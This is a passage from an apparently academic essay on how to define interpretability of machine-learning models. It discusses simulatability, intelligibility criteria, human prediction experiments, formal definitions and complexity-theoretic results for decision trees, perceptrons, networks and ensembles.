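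However, the tester would have needed to think of asthma, whereas looking inside a model can reveal problems that nobody had thought to test for. Creel describes how researchers at Google generated images to show which features an image network associated with each kind of object. The images for "dumbbell" included parts of human arms, apparently because many of the training pictures showed someone lifting the dumbbell. She thinks the engineers were unlikely to have discovered this from the network's successes alone. They could easily have tested the network on dumbbells without arms, but they had no reason to until they saw the generated images.

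Testing from outside also requires a record of results to check. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider have considered using deep networks to help choose which particle collisions to keep. The detector registers 600 million collisions a second, and the sorting procedure discards all but 100 of them. If the network wrongly discarded evidence of new physics, the physicists could not recover it. Keeping a random sample of the rejected collisions would reveal common mistakes, but the sample would probably miss the rare events that matter most.

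Krishnan can accept all of this, since her main demand is that people start from their goals, and some goals require looking inside the model. But people with such a goal need to know what they are looking for and when they have found it, and stating that means defining interpretability for that goal. Lipton's observation likewise supports having several definitions more than it supports having none. Creel attempts to provide several by distinguishing three kinds of transparency, and a physicist worried about flipped bits can ask for one kind without the others.

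Erasmus and colleagues reply similarly. They find it plausible that other solutions exist, but say it doesn't follow that people should give up on defining interpretability, particularly while so many confuse it with explainability and understandability. The case for a definition would be weaker if everyone were willing to stop using the word, but companies already advertise interpretable models and lenders already choose them for that reason. Without a definition, a rejected applicant who doubts that the lender's model is interpretable can't show that it isn't.

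## Interpretability as what a person can predict or follow

Under Lipton's condition of simulatability, one proposed definition of interpretability, a person must be able to take an input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, "step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". A rejected loan applicant could check whether a lender's model meets this condition by trying to work out the score by hand. Unlike decomposability, which concerns each step separately, simulatability requires a person to get through all of them.

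### How much the time limit excludes

Without the words "in reasonable time", the definition of simulatability would exclude no model. Anyone who can do arithmetic could simulate a language model, or a random network of the same shape, if they had enough paper and centuries to do it.

A rough count of operations shows how much the limit rules out. A linear model needs one multiplication and one addition per input, counting the addition of the bias. A typical language model uses nearly every parameter in one multiplication and one addition for each piece of text it processes, so a model with a billion parameters needs about two billion operations per piece. The times below assume that each operation takes ten seconds by hand and that the person never stops.

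| Model | Operations for one output | Time by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, 3 inputs | 6 | 1 minute |
| XOR network | 14 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| Balanced decision tree with a million leaves | 20 | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| Linear model, 10,000 inputs | 20,000 | 2.3 days |
| Handwritten-digit network | about 814,000 | 94 days |
| Language model, a billion parameters | about 2 billion | about 630 years |

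The top three models in the table qualify if the limit is an hour, and the long linear model also qualifies if it is a week. Lipton accepts that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks human abilities are limited enough that reasonable limits differ by only a few orders of magnitude. The language model would take more than five million hours, which exceeds any such limit, but people can still disagree about the models in the middle of the table.

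So simulatability classifies the clear cases correctly, but it depends only on the number of operations. A random network the size of the language model fails for the same reason as the trained one, and a random network the size of the XOR network passes.

A decision tree can become enormous while each prediction stays quick, because doubling the number of leaves adds only one question to each path. Lipton therefore suggests that there may be two kinds of simulatability, one based on the computation needed for a prediction and the other on the total size of the model. The million-leaf tree takes less computation per prediction than a linear model with 11 inputs, but it is too large for a person to grasp as a whole. Reading all 999,999 questions at ten seconds each would take 116 days, and the reader would forget most of them by the end. A rejected applicant may need only one path, but a regulator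 checking whether the tree ever treats men and women differently needs the whole tree.

### Models more capable than their readers

Other programs can be described briefly but take many steps to run. One example is Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to choose a move. The program tries many possible continuations, records how well each move turned out, and spends more time on the promising ones. A programmer can explain these rules in an afternoon, but a strong program may follow them through many thousands of continuations before each move.

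Matthew Barnett uses this example against simulatability in *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*. Anyone who could step through the program's calculation in reasonable time could play as well as the program. He concludes that a simulatable model must be at human level or below. Under this condition, a powerful tree search is uninterpretable, even though people understand how it works.

One commenter replied that training might discover a radically simple model that nobody had thought of, which people could follow easily even though it outperformed them. The commenter added that deep learning doesn't work this way. Modest examples exist outside deep learning. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) gave people a formula for apartment prices that, in its simplest form, used only floor area and number of bathrooms.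 On ordinary apartments, it was more accurate than the people it was meant to help.

Barnett's argument shows that people who can simulate a model can do as well as the model while following it, but not that they could have done as well before they had it. His objection is therefore strongest for models whose ability comes from the amount of computation they do, such as tree search and probably large networks. For those models, requiring simulatability would seem to mean giving up that ability. Lipton makes a related point about medicine, where insisting on transparent models to win doctors' trust might conflict with the longer-term aim of improving health care.

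To address this problem, Barnett distinguishes two kinds of simulatability. An algorithm has decision simulatability if a person can step through its procedure and arrive at the same output for any input. It has theory simulatability if a person can study it for a few hours, give up access to it, and then run it with a pen and a blank sheet of paper. Tree search has theory simulatability because a person can learn the rules and then apply them for as long as it takes, but a large network doesn't because nobody can memorise its weights.

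In the discussion of *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, one reader objected that a person with enough time and paper can simulate both, and that the real difference is how far each can be compressed. Barnett answered that he meant what a person can do in practice. Another reader pointed out that someone with the training data and algorithm could rebuild the network from scratch. Barnett replied that this only makes the training procedure transparent, and that the person would also have to memorise all the data and labels. He agreed that large decision trees do badly on his test, since nobody would remember all their questions.

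Theory simulatability limits how much a person has to remember, but not how long the calculation takes. It still excludes models whose descriptions are too long to remember, and other definitions measure description length directly.

Barnett also describes a way to train networks for simulatability, from a paper by Mike Wu and colleagues called *Beyond Sparsity*. During training, they fit a decision tree to the network's own predictions on $N$ examples and penalise the network by the average number of questions on a path through that tree:

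$$\Omega = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{PathLength}(\text{tree},\, x_n)$$

Gradient descent can't use this penalty directly, so a second neural network estimates it. The finished trees agreed with their networks on about 85–90% of test examples. A reader asked how anyone should interpret the network when the two disagree, and Barnett had no full answer. The penalty also has the weakness that the million-leaf tree exposed, because it counts the questions on a path rather than all the questions in the tree. A balanced tree with a million leaves would score only 20.

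### Seeing consequences without calculating

Someone can carry out every step of a model's calculation without gaining any idea of what the model tends to do. The philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that understanding depends on intelligible theories, offers a criterion that separates these two abilities. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its qualitatively characteristic consequences without performing exact calculations. That is, they can foresee the kind or direction of a result, though not necessarily the number. For example, someone who pictures a gas as a crowd of fast particles can see that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, because the particles will hit the walls harder. De Regt treats this as one criterion among several, so a theory that fails it might still be intelligible in another way.

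The staircase light shows the difference. One person works through the XOR network for all four combinations of switch positions and correctly gets 0, 1, 1 and 0. Another notices that raising one switch increases the output by 1 and then raising the other decreases it by 1, so flipping either switch always changes the light. The first person could have noticed this too, but didn't need to in order to do the arithmetic.

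With larger models, a person can have one of the two abilities without the other. Nobody would work through the linear model with 10,000 inputs by hand, but a reader can see from its form that raising a given input by one always changes the output by the same amount, whatever the other inputs are. A chess player who knows how tree search works can expect it to miss some traps that begin with an unpromising move, since it spends little time on such moves. Anyone can follow a path through the million-leaf tree, but nobody can foresee how the tree will treat people who often change jobs without running many cases through it.

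De Regt wrote about scientific theories, and applying his criterion to networks raises two difficulties. First, regular users of a language model can predict much of its behaviour, such as that it will answer a French question in French, from experience with the model rather than from its weights. The criterion therefore has to require that people draw the consequences from an account of how the model works. Second, it is hard to decide which consequences are characteristic. Anyone who knows that a language model's weights are random can predict, without calculating anything, that it will produce gibberish. If that counts, the random network meets the criterion more easily than the trained one. A definition based on this criterion would have to name the consequences that matter, such as which applicants a lender's model turns down.

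### What people manage in experiments

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested both abilities on people in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had fully tried. Each person worked with a small decision tree, a small logistic regression and a small neural network. The tree was a flow chart and the other two were worksheets with blanks to fill in, so participants needed no more than arithmetic. The inputs were numbers without real-world meaning, with labels such as *a* and *b*.

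Participants first ran each model on one input and answered yes or no. They then saw a slightly altered input and had to predict the model's answer. For the two worksheet models, they could look at their earlier calculations but had no blanks to redo them. Guessing would get half the answers right on either task.

| Model | Ran the model correctly | Answered the "what if" question correctly | Both correct |
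|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People did better than chance at running a tiny neural network step by step, but when asked the "what if" question of how a small change would affect the result, their score was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. This is roughly the gap between execution and insight that de Regt's criterion describes.

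Slack and colleagues also counted the operations that each model performs. As the count rose, people took longer, sometimes more than half an hour for a network, but their accuracy clearly fell only for decision trees. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, so Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with more than about 100 operations. They can't tell whether the number of operations or the type of model caused the failures, because no tree or regression in the study had a comparable count.

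Their counting method gives 17 operations for a path of five questions and 32 for a path of ten, or three per question plus two. A prediction from the million-leaf tree, with 20 questions per path, would therefore take 62 operations, well under 100. So the experiment gives a rough value for "reasonable", but only for the work of making a single prediction.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had already tested whether a model that people can predict is also more useful to them. In their first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments in New York City. Four groups of about 250 had a linear model to help them, and a fifth group had no model. The researchers varied whether the model used two inputs or eight and whether its weights were visible or hidden. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two-input and eight-input versions gave the same rounded predictions for all but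 one of them, so differences between the groups with a model came from how the model looked.

After ten practice apartments, the participants saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. As the researchers expected, people who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all eight weights did worse than everyone else, including people who saw no weights.

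This last result is surprising if simulatability means being able to do the calculation. The eight-input model needs 16 operations, which would take under three minutes at ten seconds each. But participants received a flat $2.50 regardless of how well they guessed, and it seems unlikely that many did the calculation. The experiment measured what people do with a visible model, which may be much less than what they could do. What people do probably matters more for a definition meant to protect loan applicants or patients.

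Being able to predict the model also didn't help people use it. Those who saw the simple model's weights followed its advice no more closely than those with the hidden eight-input model, although following it more closely would have improved their estimates. For one apartment with three bathrooms but only one bedroom, the model's price was far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom and ignored the odd layout. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same results. When the researchers added a note about the unusual layouts in a later experiment, the difference essentially disappeared. They suspect that the visible weights had overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the bathrooms.

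A hospital wants an interpretable model partly so that someone will notice an error like the one about asthma. These experiments suggest that people can find a model easier to predict and still be less likely to notice its errors. But the participants were members of the public, not doctors, and the effect depended on whether anything drew their attention to the odd case.

Other abilities may not depend on the same properties of a model. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) measured whether people could use explanations of two models' decisions to pick the more accurate model. It found no evidence that the number of features in the explanation made a difference.

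Researchers still use prediction tasks. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) measures how much the correctness of explanations affects people's accuracy in predicting an AI system's decisions on 20 cases. The study treats enabling such predictions as a minimal requirement for an explanation, but cautions that people who predict a system well may still not work well with it. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) adds a task in which users change one attribute of a case so that the prediction changes, which is close to what a rejected applicant wants to know. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) compares how well people predict a language model before and after they see its explanations of its own answers. People may already predict the model well from general knowledge, so only the improvement can be attributed to the explanations.

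### When the reader is a function

To turn prediction into a mathematical definition, one has to replace the person with something that has outputs. Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, consider two systems, A and B. System B is δ-interpretable by A on an input $x$ if their outputs are close:

$$\mathrm{dist}\big(f^{(a)}(x),\; f^{(b)}(x)\big) < \delta$$

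The degree to which A can interpret B is the share of B's inputs on which this holds.

The definition is trivial if A may be any system, because A could then be an exact copy of B. The distance between their outputs would be zero on every input, so A would interpret B completely, whether B is a language model or a random network. Pan and Zhang also give a stricter version, in which A's intermediate results must include a sequence that matches B's step by step, but a copy satisfies this too.

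Pan and Zhang intend A to be a human being, which rules out literal copies but leaves other problems. The handwritten-digit network labels 97% of new images correctly, so someone who reads all the digits correctly agrees with it on 97% of them. Under the version of the definition that compares only outputs, the network is therefore 97% interpretable to that person, even if they have never heard of hidden units. If another network could read smudged digits that people can't, each of those images would lower its interpretability score. Barnett's objection applies here too, since a model is rated less interpretable for being better than its reader.

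The stricter version has the opposite problem. Because it sets no time limit, a person with a pencil can satisfy it by writing down every intermediate value of a network. Pan and Zhang presumably have ordinary human recognition in mind, but they admit that nobody can describe it well enough to compare it with a network. People might recognise a 4 as two crossing strokes, as a stroke and a plus sign, or without any conscious steps. In practice, Pan and Zhang train a network one layer at a time, show a user what each unit responds to, and keep the units that the user finds meaningful. This checks the content of the parts, but not whether anyone can predict or follow the whole network.

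A milder form of the copy problem affects recent experiments. Human studies are hard to run at scale, so some researchers have a language model read the explanation and predict the output of the model being explained. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulators can make predictions without relying on the explanations. A simulator that resembles the model under test could predict it well by working out the same answer independently. Its success would then reveal little about whether the explanation would help a person.

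### Agreement on every input

Barbiero and colleagues keep the user in the definition and add a translation between the model's terms and the user's. In an example from their 2025 paper, a user translates the features $X_1 = 1$ as "one" and $X_2 = 1$ as "red", and the output $Y = 1$ as "even". Suppose the objects are printed zeros and ones.

| $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Model's output $Y$ | Input in the user's terms | User's own answer |
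|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Not a one, red | Even |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Not a one, not red | Even |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A one, not red | Not even |

One can get an answer in the user's terms either by running the model and translating its output, or by translating the input and letting the user work out the answer. In each row, both methods give the same answer. If they do so for every possible input, the model has inference equivariance for that user.

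The words "every possible input" matter because the table has no row for the fourth possible input, a red digit one. The user would answer that it isn't even, but a model that outputs 1 whenever the object is either red or not a one would fit all three rows and get this case wrong.

With $n$ yes-or-no features there are $2^n$ rows, so each new feature doubles the number to check, and even the 10-by-10 image has too many. They claim in both papers that it has more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe. This is mistaken, since it has about $10^{30}$ rows and the usual estimate for the atoms is around $10^{80}$, but a 17-by-17 image would have more rows than that.

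Barbiero and colleagues (2026) call the ability to predict a model's output "essential (but not enough)" for interpretability. It isn't enough because models with the same outputs can work differently inside, so a user could predict all of them without knowing how any of them works. The claim that it is essential is more doubtful, because nobody can predict the moves of a strong tree search in their head, but its programmers understand it.

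They add three conditions. Information invariance requires a smaller set of variables $Z$ that keeps everything in the input $X$ that matters for the output:

$$H(Z) \ll H(X) \qquad \text{and} \qquad I(Y;\, X \mid Z) = 0$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the amount of information a variable carries. The second formula means that someone who already knows $Z$ learns nothing more about the output from $X$. Concept-closure invariance requires the model's variables to mean what the user's words mean. For example, translating "black" as the French "noir" is correct because both words apply to the same objects, but translating it as "un" is not. Structural invariance requires the model to belong to a class that the user can reason about.

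| Condition | What Barbiero and colleagues say it excludes |
|---|---|
| Information invariance | Methods that explain a decision by scoring the original inputs, such as individual pixels, because they don't guarantee a smaller set of variables |
| Concept-closure invariance | Decision trees and additive models that work on pixels or other inputs without a familiar meaning |
| Structural invariance | Models that have meaningful variables but connect them to the output through an arbitrary neural network; for medical risk scores, also networks that don't guarantee that the score moves in one direction as a risk factor rises |

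The last condition depends on the user, as XOR shows. Barbiero and colleagues imagine a student who can reason only with weighted sums passed through a sigmoid, and a researcher who can also use max(0, $x_1 + x_2 - 1$), the hidden unit $h_2$ of the XOR network. An XOR model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student, because no weighted sum computes it. Barbiero and colleagues take each user's class of models as given, and it may include a requirement such as sparsity. Without such a requirement, a user who can reason about linear models of any length has no structural reason to reject the one with 10,000 inputs.

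### The clause against trivial models

Barbiero and colleagues also exclude trivial models. They say they are interested in models whose output depends on more than one input, and their formula rules out models that merely copy one of the inputs. This clause deals with tasks that are too easy, so it would exclude the rule "reject anyone with more than five late payments", which is about as interpretable as a model can be, but keep every large network, trained or random. The danger for a definition is trivial satisfaction, where complicated models pass without anyone understanding them, and the clause does not prevent that.

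The other conditions have to prevent that, and they can fail to. Suppose a lender's decisions come from a network with a billion parameters. We define two variables:

- $C_1$: the applicant is under 40 and the network approves the loan.
- $C_2$: the applicant is 40 or over and the network approves the loan.

The lender approves the loan if $C_1$ or $C_2$ is true. These two variables carry far less information than the application but keep everything that matters for the decision. Their descriptions use ordinary words, and almost anyone can reason about "or". A user who knows $C_1$ and $C_2$ can predict every decision correctly. The decision depends on both variables, so the clause wouldn't help even if we applied it to them instead of the original inputs. But nobody has learned anything about how the network decides, because its entire calculation happens in the step from the application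 to $C_1$ and $C_2$.

Barbiero and colleagues could reply that these variables don't satisfy concept closure. A user's concept has to pick out the same cases as the model's variable, and no user can tell which applicants the network approves without running it. This reply seems right, but it makes closure hard to verify. To know that a network's variable for "red" matches what people call red, someone would have to compare the two on every possible image, and a table of those comparisons would again have too many rows. Using concepts therefore makes the step from concepts to output easier to check, but not the step from input to concepts.

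### A table that anyone can follow

A person could use the lookup table for 10-by-10 images even though it has about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ rows. If the rows were sorted by the first pixel, then the second and so on, checking each pixel would halve the rows left to search. A reader would find the right row after 100 checks, or in about 17 minutes at ten seconds each. The table is therefore simulatable within an hour, if simulatability is measured by the work needed for one prediction. A user who is allowed to consult the table can also predict its output correctly for every input, however the labels were chosen.

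The table fails the tests that limit size or memory, because nobody could read all of it or reproduce it on blank paper after a few hours of study. It also fails de Regt's criterion, unless it is as short as the four-row table for XOR, where a reader can see all the rows together and notice the pattern.

Suppose a reader looks up an image that the table labels as a 4 and wonders whether changing one pixel would change the label. The only way to be sure is to look up the row for the changed image. The reader might guess that the label would stay the same, but that guess would come from knowing what a 4 looks like, because the row includes no reason for its label.

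## Interpretability as how hard questions about the model are to answer

A rejected loan applicant may care less about recomputing the score than about learning what would have to change for the lender to approve the loan, or which facts on the form were enough to decide the outcome regardless of the others. A computer can work on such questions even when the model is far too large for a person to step through. So perhaps a model is interpretable if a computer can answer these questions about it quickly.

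Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) made this idea precise in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They compare whole classes of models, such as all decision trees or all neural networks, and call one class more interpretable than another if questions about its members take less computation to answer. Their example is a journal that uses a machine-learning system to accept or reject papers. The editor could tell a rejected author that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have been enough, that the journal rejects any paper with more than ten pages in a font smaller than 11 points, or that it accepts only one in 20 papers that cite nothing it has published.

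### Grades of difficulty

Computer scientists grade a problem by how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input. Here the input is the model together with the case in question. For an input of size $n = 100$, a method that takes $n^2$ steps needs 10,000, while one that takes $2^n$ steps needs about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$.

| Class | What its problems have in common | Example |
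|---|---|---|
| Polynomial time | The steps grow no faster than some fixed power of the size | Sorting a list |
| NP | A "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time | Can any setting of its variables make this logical formula true? |
| coNP | A "no" has such evidence | Is the formula true for every setting? |
| The level above NP, $\Sigma_2^p$ | A "yes" needs a choice that survives every possible response | Can we set some variables so that the formula is true however someone else sets the rest? |
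| #P | The answer is a count | How many settings make the formula true? |

A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as hard as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Most computer scientists believe that NP-complete problems have no fast algorithms, but nobody has proved it. The results below rest on assumptions of this kind.

Write $Q(C)$ for the problem of answering question $Q$ about models in class $C$. Barceló and colleagues call $C_1$ strictly more interpretable than $C_2$ with respect to $Q$ if there are complexity classes $K_1$ and $K_2$ such that

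$$Q(C_1) \in K_1, \qquad Q(C_2) \text{ is hard for } K_2, \qquad K_1 \subsetneq K_2.$$

The last condition means that $K_2$ contains everything in $K_1$ and more.

### Three questions worked by hand

They study models whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1, and ask three main questions about them:

1. What is the smallest number of inputs that one must flip to change the output?
2. What is the smallest set of input values that fixes the output, whatever the remaining inputs are? Such a set is a sufficient reason.
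3. If some inputs are fixed and the rest are open, how many ways of filling in the rest give the output 1?

A perceptron compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. For example, a perceptron with three binary inputs might output 1 if $3x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ is at least 3, and 0 otherwise. On the input (1, 0, 0) the sum is 3, so the output is 1. Flipping $x_1$ lowers the sum to 0, so a single flip is enough to change the output. The value $x_1 = 1$ is also a sufficient reason for the output, because the other two inputs can only add to the sum. If $x_1$ is fixed at 1, all four ways of filling in $x_2$ and $x_3$ give the output 1. If only $x_2$ is fixed, at 0, then two of the four ways of filling in $x_1$ and $x_3$ give the output 1.

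The XOR network gives 1 on the input (1, 0), and here too a single flip changes the output. But the smallest sufficient reason consists of both $x_1$ and $x_2$. Knowing that $x_1 = 1$ isn't enough, since the output is 0 if $x_2$ is also 1, and knowing that $x_2 = 0$ isn't enough either, since the output is 0 if $x_1$ is also 0.

A simple method finds the smallest sufficient reason for any perceptron's output. It ranks the inputs by how strongly each supports the output, then adds them to the reason in that order until the remaining inputs can't change it. This works because each input contributes to the sum independently of the others. XOR has no such ranking because flipping $x_1$ raises or lowers the output depending on $x_2$.

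### Trees, perceptrons and networks

Barceló and colleagues classified these questions by difficulty for three classes of models. They represented trees by a slightly larger class, free binary decision diagrams, in which branches may merge and no path tests the same input twice. Their networks are ordinary feedforward networks with ReLU units. They added the simpler task of checking whether a proposed reason is sufficient.

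| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Complete for the level above NP |
| Checking a sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

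The complexity classes follow from the form of the questions. A computer can check a claim that two particular flips change a network's output by running the network on the flipped input, so the first question is in NP. One counterexample refutes a claim that a set of values is sufficient, so the checking task is in coNP. Finding the *smallest* sufficient reason requires searching among sets and checking that a set gives the same output however the remaining values are filled in. Both parts are hard for networks, but only the search is hard for a tree, because a computer can check a given set by going through the leaves.

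The table matches the common opinion that trees and linear models are more interpretable than networks, except that perceptrons and networks get the same grade for counting. It doesn't settle whether trees or linear models are more interpretable, because each does better than the other on one question.

It also bears on the argument that understanding the parts gives understanding of the whole. A neuron differs from a perceptron only in applying ReLU to its weighted sum instead of a threshold. Three of the four questions are easy to answer for one perceptron, but all four are hard for a network of many such units. Someone could therefore quickly answer those three questions for every unit, know how the units are connected, and still have no practical way to answer them for the network.

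This requires only simple units. For inputs of 0 or 1, max(0, 1 − x) computes "not x", and max(0, $x_1 + \dots + x_n - (n-1)$) computes "all n inputs are 1". With two inputs, the second unit is the hidden unit $h_2$ of the XOR network. Barceló and colleagues show that such units can be combined to compute any logical formula. Suppose a network computes a long formula and outputs 0 on some input. Deciding whether any change at all to that input would produce a 1 means deciding whether the formula can ever be true, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

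The grades in the table can't separate shallow networks from deep ones, because the questions are already this hard with only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues therefore used parameterised complexity, a finer scale that treats one number in the problem as small. On this scale, they prove that for the smallest-change question, networks with $3t + 3$ layers are strictly more interpretable than networks with $9t + 27$ layers, for every $t \geq 1$. For example, networks with 6 layers are more interpretable than networks with 36. The proof covers only networks whose weights have few digits relative to the number of neurons, and it assumes that a certain hierarchy of complexity classes never collapses. It also doesn't rank networks that are closer in depth, such as 6 layers against 7 or 20.

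### Simple models that vote

An ensemble is a group of models that vote on the output, such as a random forest, which consists of decision trees. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) asks how many simple models an ensemble needs before questions about it become hard to answer. The paper also turns the comparison between model classes into a definition, under which a model is interpretable if a computer can efficiently generate explanations of its decisions.

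An ensemble of just two linear models can make a question hard to answer. Suppose each input is 0 or 1, the first model votes yes if $4x_1 + 7x_2 + 9x_3 + 15x_4$ is at least 20, the second votes yes if the same sum is at most 20, and the ensemble accepts a case only if both vote yes. It then accepts exactly when the sum is 20. If all inputs are 0, the ensemble rejects the case, and changing the inputs can reverse this if and only if some of the numbers 4, 7, 9 and 15 add up to 20, as 4, 7 and 9 do. Deciding whether such numbers exist is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, and no known method is always fast for a hundred very long numbers. Bassan and colleagues use this problem in their proof for two perceptrons.

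| Question | Ensembles of decision trees | Ensembles of linear models |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Polynomial time for any fixed number of trees | Hard from 2 models |
| Checking a sufficient reason | Polynomial time for any fixed number of trees | Hard from 2 models |
| Smallest sufficient reason | Hard from 1 tree | Hard from 2 models, and as hard as for networks from 5 |
| Counting completions | Polynomial time for any fixed number of trees | Hard from 1 model |

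Trees do better because a computer can check every combination of one leaf from each tree. With $k$ trees of $m$ leaves there are $m^k$ combinations, so the number of trees matters far more than their size. Two trees with 400 leaves each have 160,000 combinations. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have the same 800 leaves in total but about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations. Making the members smaller therefore doesn't help if their number is unlimited, and Bassan and colleagues prove that all these questions stay hard even when every member is below a fixed size. They advise practitioners to prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones. A person might well prefer the shallow ones, since anyone can read a tree with eight leaves, though nobody could work out by eye how a hundred of them would vote.

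Voting does not make questions about neural networks harder to answer, because a single network can compute the same output as several networks and their vote.

The pair of linear models strongly supports the parts argument, because it has just two members and a one-line rule for combining them. But it also counts against defining interpretability by how hard questions about a model are to answer. Anyone can understand this ensemble completely, because it accepts a case when the chosen numbers add up to 20. With long numbers, the description would be just as clear, but no known fast method could answer the question about changes. So a model can be easy to understand even when some questions about it are hard to answer.

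### One decision or all decisions

A regulator may want to know which inputs matter to a model in general. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, call a set of inputs a global sufficient reason if knowing their values always determines the output, whatever the other inputs are. For the perceptron that compares $3x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ with 3, the input $x_1$ is enough. The sum is at least 3 when $x_1$ is 1 and at most 2 when $x_1$ is 0, so $x_2$ and $x_3$ never affect the output even though their weights aren't zero.

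With three inputs this is easy to see. In general, someone who wants to know whether $x_2$ ever matters has to find out whether the other weights can add up to a total just below the threshold, so that $x_2$ tips it over. That is close to the subset-sum problem again, and it explains why perceptrons lose their advantage:

| Smallest sufficient reason | For one decision | For all decisions |
|---|---|---|
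| Decision diagrams | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Perceptrons | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Networks | Complete for the level above NP | coNP-complete |

For trees and networks, the general question is easier than the one about a single decision. The number of minimal sufficient reasons for one decision can grow almost as fast as $2^n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs, and a computer may have to search through them for the smallest. But Bassan, Amir and Katz prove that a model has only one minimal *global* reason, made up of every input that makes a difference in at least one case. A computer can therefore test the inputs one at a time and discard those that never make a difference. For a network, each test is still hard, but only one is needed per input.

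For other questions, the order is reversed, and one decision is easier to analyze than all decisions. An input is necessary to a decision if it belongs to every sufficient reason for it, which is true exactly when changing that input alone can change the output. For one decision by a network, a computer can check this by changing the input and rerunning the network. Determining whether the input is necessary to *every* decision is coNP-complete.

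The regulator may also learn very little from the global answer. In a large model, almost every input probably makes a difference in some case, so the list of inputs that matter would be nearly the full list. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) report that critics raise this objection to strict sufficient reasons in general. Their paper, *Unifying Formal Explanations*, studies a weaker kind, which only has to preserve the output with at least a chosen probability.

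This makes single decisions harder to explain in one respect, because learning another fact can lower the probability of the decision. Suppose a light is on when at least one of two switches is up, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. The left switch is down and the right one is up, so the light is on. Before either position is known, the probability that the light is on is 3/4. Learning that the left switch is down lowers it to 1/2, and then learning that the right one is up raises it to 1. A method that drops inputs one at a time can therefore stop too early. Even for decision trees, finding a reason from which nothing more can be dropped is NP-hard. Averaged over all cases, however, more information never lowers the probability, which makes the global version solvable in polynomial time for trees with independent inputs.

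Bassan, Huang and Katz show that if the probabilities come from a fixed set of recorded cases, a computer can find a minimal global reason of this kind in polynomial time for *any* model that it can run in polynomial time. This result is useful to anyone who needs such a reason, but it also means that a definition of interpretability based on this question would count every such model as interpretable. How strict the definition is therefore depends on which question is chosen.

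### Where interactions bring the difficulty back

An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results, as a one-layer KAN does. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) found that the difficulty of answering questions about these models depends on what values the inputs can take. If each input has a short fixed list of possible values, a computer can try them all to find the highest and lowest points of each curve, then rank the inputs as it would for a perceptron. Finding the smallest change and the smallest sufficient reason then takes polynomial time, even if a separate neural network produces each curve.

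If the inputs can be any number in a range, the difficulty depends on how the curves are made. Smooth curves built from short polynomial pieces remain easy to handle, because a formula gives their highest and lowest points. If the components are networks, even finding these points can be hard. Counting completions is hard for every kind of additive model, but it becomes feasible when each input has few possible values and the weights are coarsely rounded. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz therefore suggest rounding the weights or grouping input values to make explanations easier to compute.

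Additive models can't represent XOR directly, because the effect of one input depends on the other. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) studied models whose components may depend on several inputs at once. They used a verifier, which is a program that proves facts about a network's outputs. In a purely additive model, the number of verifier calls needed to find the smallest sufficient reason grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. If components may combine even a fixed number of inputs, finding that reason becomes as hard as it is for networks in general.

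Refaeli and colleagues found two ways around this. The first is to require that the components overlap only sparsely in the inputs they use, which resembles Simon's condition that groups of parts interact weakly. The second is to require a stronger kind of reason. Suppose two components share an input $x_2$ that is not fixed. If $x_2$ is 0, they contribute −2 and 3 to the score, and if it is 1, they contribute 3 and −2. The score is 1 either way, so the fixed inputs are a sufficient reason for a positive score. The stronger test rejects this reason because it sets $x_2$ separately for each component, which gives a worst case of −2 − 2 = −4. The test may require longer reasons than necessary, but it never accepts an insufficient one, and a computer can examine each component separately. On nine benchmarks, the two methods gave much shorter explanations than standard algorithms, for models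 that were much more accurate than purely additive ones.

These results suggest that having many components, or complicated ones, does not necessarily make questions about a model hard to answer if the components' effects simply add up. The questions become hard again when components share inputs freely.

### Easy for a computer, hard for a person

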